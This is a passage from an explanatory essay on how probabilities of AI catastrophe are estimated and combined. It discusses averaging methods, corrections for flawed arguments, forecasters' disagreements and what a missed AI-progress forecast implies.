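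Omitting a route to catastrophe has the opposite effect. The product covers only catastrophes that pass through all six steps, so any other route adds to the total probability. Some researchers think that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right, because any one of many AI developers could cause the disaster. They would instead multiply the chances of each thing going well to estimate the probability of survival.

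### Low-risk worlds and the average

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* goes beyond the 18.7% figure by estimating a distribution of risk. It picks one respondent's answer at random for each of six steps, multiplies the six answers, and repeats this 5,000 times. Each product is the risk in a world that might be the real one. The risk was below 3% in about half of these worlds and 50% or more in about 5% of them. The essay reports 1.6% as its best single estimate, based on the geometric mean of the odds across all the worlds, which is equivalent to averaging the log-odds.

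The low results are common because one small answer makes the whole product small. If five steps each have a probability of 60% and the sixth has a probability of 1%, the product is under 0.1%. A single high answer can't make the product large, because no step can have a probability above 100%.

That explains the shape of the distribution, but it doesn't justify 1.6% as the probability of catastrophe. If the answers for different steps are independent, the ordinary average of all the products equals the product of the averages, which is 18.7%, so the rare high-risk worlds exactly offset the low-risk ones in that average.

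A commenter objected that bets should use the ordinary average when only one of the worlds can be real, as with the lottery envelopes.

The economist replied that the geometric mean is a reasonable default for pooling different people's forecasts, and that the spread of results matters more than any single number. Both points have some merit. A funder would want to know whether the world is safe or dangerous, and the survey suggests which questions might reveal this. But the spread comes from disagreement among 42 people, and mixing their answers produces combinations that perhaps none of them believed.

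The same method can also make catastrophe look more likely. For example, a chain might have two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. If catastrophe needs both steps, its average probability is 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 12.5%. If survival needs both, the average probability of catastrophe is 75%, but the geometric mean gives 87.5%. With the geometric mean, greater uncertainty about the steps lowers the estimate in the first case and raises it in the second, even without new evidence about AI, while the ordinary average stays the same.

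According to the essay, its result depends on catastrophe requiring every step. If a reader gave that assumption a 20% chance of being wrong, and catastrophe a 10% chance in that case, the 1.6% estimate would rise to 3.3% and the 18.7% estimate would fall to 17%. The choice of average affects the estimate much more here than the correction for a flawed argument does.

### Three models of the future

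The correction formula has two cases, a sound argument and a flawed one, but it works in the same way for three or more. In an example from the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, somebody called Harriet can't decide between three views of AI:

| View | Her confidence in it | Chance of doom if it is right | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rapidly becomes unstoppable | 5% | almost 100% | 5% |
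| Progress is slower, and warnings lead to safeguards | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Current AI is mostly hype | 25% | 1 in a trillion | almost nothing |

Her P(doom) is 5.7%, and nearly nine tenths of it comes from a view she thinks is probably wrong. If she cut her confidence in that view from 5% to 1% and added the difference to her confidence in the second view, her P(doom) would fall to about 1.7%. News about weak safeguards might raise the 1% in the second row, but it would hardly affect the other two rows. Keeping the three views separate makes it much clearer what new evidence should change.

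The same post warns against turning ignorance into numbers. In its example, a cosmologist has no idea how likely our world is to be a simulation that somebody will switch off. When pressed for an answer, he spreads his confidence evenly over 100 ranges, from between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹ up to between 10% and 100%. A journalist takes the average and reports a 1 in 230 chance of doom. About 90% of that figure comes from the top range, which the cosmologist weighted at 1% only because he wanted to treat every range alike.

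The journalist's arithmetic is right, but the input is poor. If the cosmologist had started at 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, with 1,000 ranges, the answer would have been one in 2,300, and he has no more evidence for one starting point than for the other. A fallback probability for AI could go wrong in the same way if someone chose it just to sound humble. Harriet's figures are also guesses, but each belongs to a view that she can examine and argue about.

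### Why danger arguments might be flawed

Sempere, a forecaster, thinks people with very high estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe have overlooked several reasons for doubt. One is that the arguments rely on concepts that may not fit real AI. Much of the early work was about a machine with fixed goals that planned perfectly to achieve them, and he is unsure how much of it applies to current systems. A long chain of reasoning can fail if its terms change meaning between steps, even when each step looks valid.

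He also objects to drawing conclusions about the near future from the extreme case. He accepts that an arbitrarily powerful AI would be dangerous. But the first AI to match human abilities would not necessarily be as powerful, and the danger might first appear in a milder form that people can deal with.

His most interesting reason is that people who find AI risk plausible may spend years developing the case for it, while those who think it is nonsense usually leave to work on something else. Sempere and his colleagues compare this with Christian apologetics, where believers have answers ready for every common objection and few unbelievers have studied the subject as closely. A newcomer who sees the objections fail one after another may then trust the conclusion too much.

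Reviewers' sympathy for an argument can have a large effect on f, the probability that the argument is flawed. Suppose an argument starts with a 20% chance of being flawed, and ten people review it and find nothing wrong. If each reviewer had an independent 50% chance of finding a real flaw, f would fall to about 0.02%. But if they were all so sympathetic that each had only a 5% chance, f would fall only to 13%.

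One critic replied that Sempere overstates the imbalance. People have argued about AI risk for so long that searching harder for new points on one side should make less difference than it once did. Social pressure also works in the other direction, because machines killing everyone sounds like science fiction and most people outside the field are embarrassed to take the idea seriously.

Sempere proposes a calculation very close to that of Ord and colleagues. The main flaw it allows for is that a model's concepts are not good enough to support its reasoning. His own estimate of doom is about 10%, and this kind of doubt can't explain all of his disagreement with someone who estimates 96%. With a fallback probability of 5%, the argument would need about a 95% chance of being flawed to bring 96% down to 10%. He also disagrees with the steps of the argument, giving only about a 40% chance that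 building the relevant kind of AI will be possible and affordable by 2070.

### Are the figures any use for policy?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects to low estimates as well as high ones. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the spread of answers in the 2022 tournament. Participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, yet the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, a quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The Cosmos Institute adds that no model connects today's findings about AI behaviour to a probability of extinction, whereas epidemiologists could feed hospital data on COVID into models and compare the results with actual deaths.

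A good track record doesn't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. That forecaster would overestimate the probability of a one-in-a-million event by a factor of 10,000. Yet it would take around 100 million forecasts to show which forecaster was better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

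This is a serious problem for interpreting a figure like 0.38%, which might stand for any smaller probability. It is less of a problem for distinguishing 1% from 40%, because a forecaster who regularly gave 40% to events that happen 1% of the time would have a clearly poor record after a few dozen questions. However, skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody knows the probability, policies should also make sense in case it is high, and that the claim that restrictions would increase the risk needs evidence too. The reply seems right, because an unreliable estimate of 10% is no reason to assume 0.01%, and a government that does nothing is also relying on an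 assumption about the probability.

Another reader objected that the probability of a catastrophe depends on how much people are expected to do to prevent it, a problem that better forecasting wouldn't solve. If astronomers were certain to deflect an asteroid, the chance of it hitting the Earth would be almost zero, but they would still need to deflect it. The useful figure is the chance of an impact if people do nothing. For AI it is hard to say what doing nothing means, because companies already try to make their products reliable and controllable for commercial reasons. Two people who agree about the technology could give P(doom) figures of 2% and 20% because they expect different efforts to make it safe.

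### What a missed forecast implies

Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress. Robins notes that they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year. He suggests that their estimates of AI risk might be off by a similar margin.

The miss is evidence about how the superforecasters forecast AI. Suppose a reader had thought there was a 10% chance that the superforecasters' understanding of AI progress was badly wrong, and that, if it was, a gold medal by 2025 was 50% likely. After the medal, the reader should raise that 10% to about 71%.

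That calculation assumes that somebody picked the Olympiad question before knowing the answer. But if perfectly calibrated superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to each of 50 unrelated events, there would still be about a 69% chance of at least one happening. Misses on AI would be stronger evidence if most were in the same direction, with progress coming sooner than forecast.

Even then, f for a forecast of progress differs from f for a forecast of catastrophe. The low catastrophe figures depend on at least two beliefs: that AI will advance slowly, and that even very capable AI is unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity. The Olympiad result counts against the first but has little bearing on the second, which depends on how AI systems behave, how people respond and how hard it is to kill so many people.

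The experts' median estimate for 2100 is five times as high if AI progress is rapid as it is if progress is slow, at 10% rather than 2%. If the superforecasters had assumed slow progress and would raise their estimate by the same factor for rapid progress, their 2.4% would become 12%. Their error in forecasting the Olympiad medal doesn't justify scaling up their catastrophe estimates by the same margin. If we count the medal as having had a probability of 100%, they underestimated it by a factor of 43, and multiplying their 0.88% for 2050 by 43 would give 38%.

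A reader who relied on a safety argument that depended on slow progress should now assign a much higher probability, f, to that argument being flawed. If f rose from 10% to 70% while the fallback probability, b, stayed at 5%, the corrected value of a stated 0.01% estimate would rise from 0.5% to 3.5%. If b was also estimated on the assumption of slow progress, it would have to rise too.
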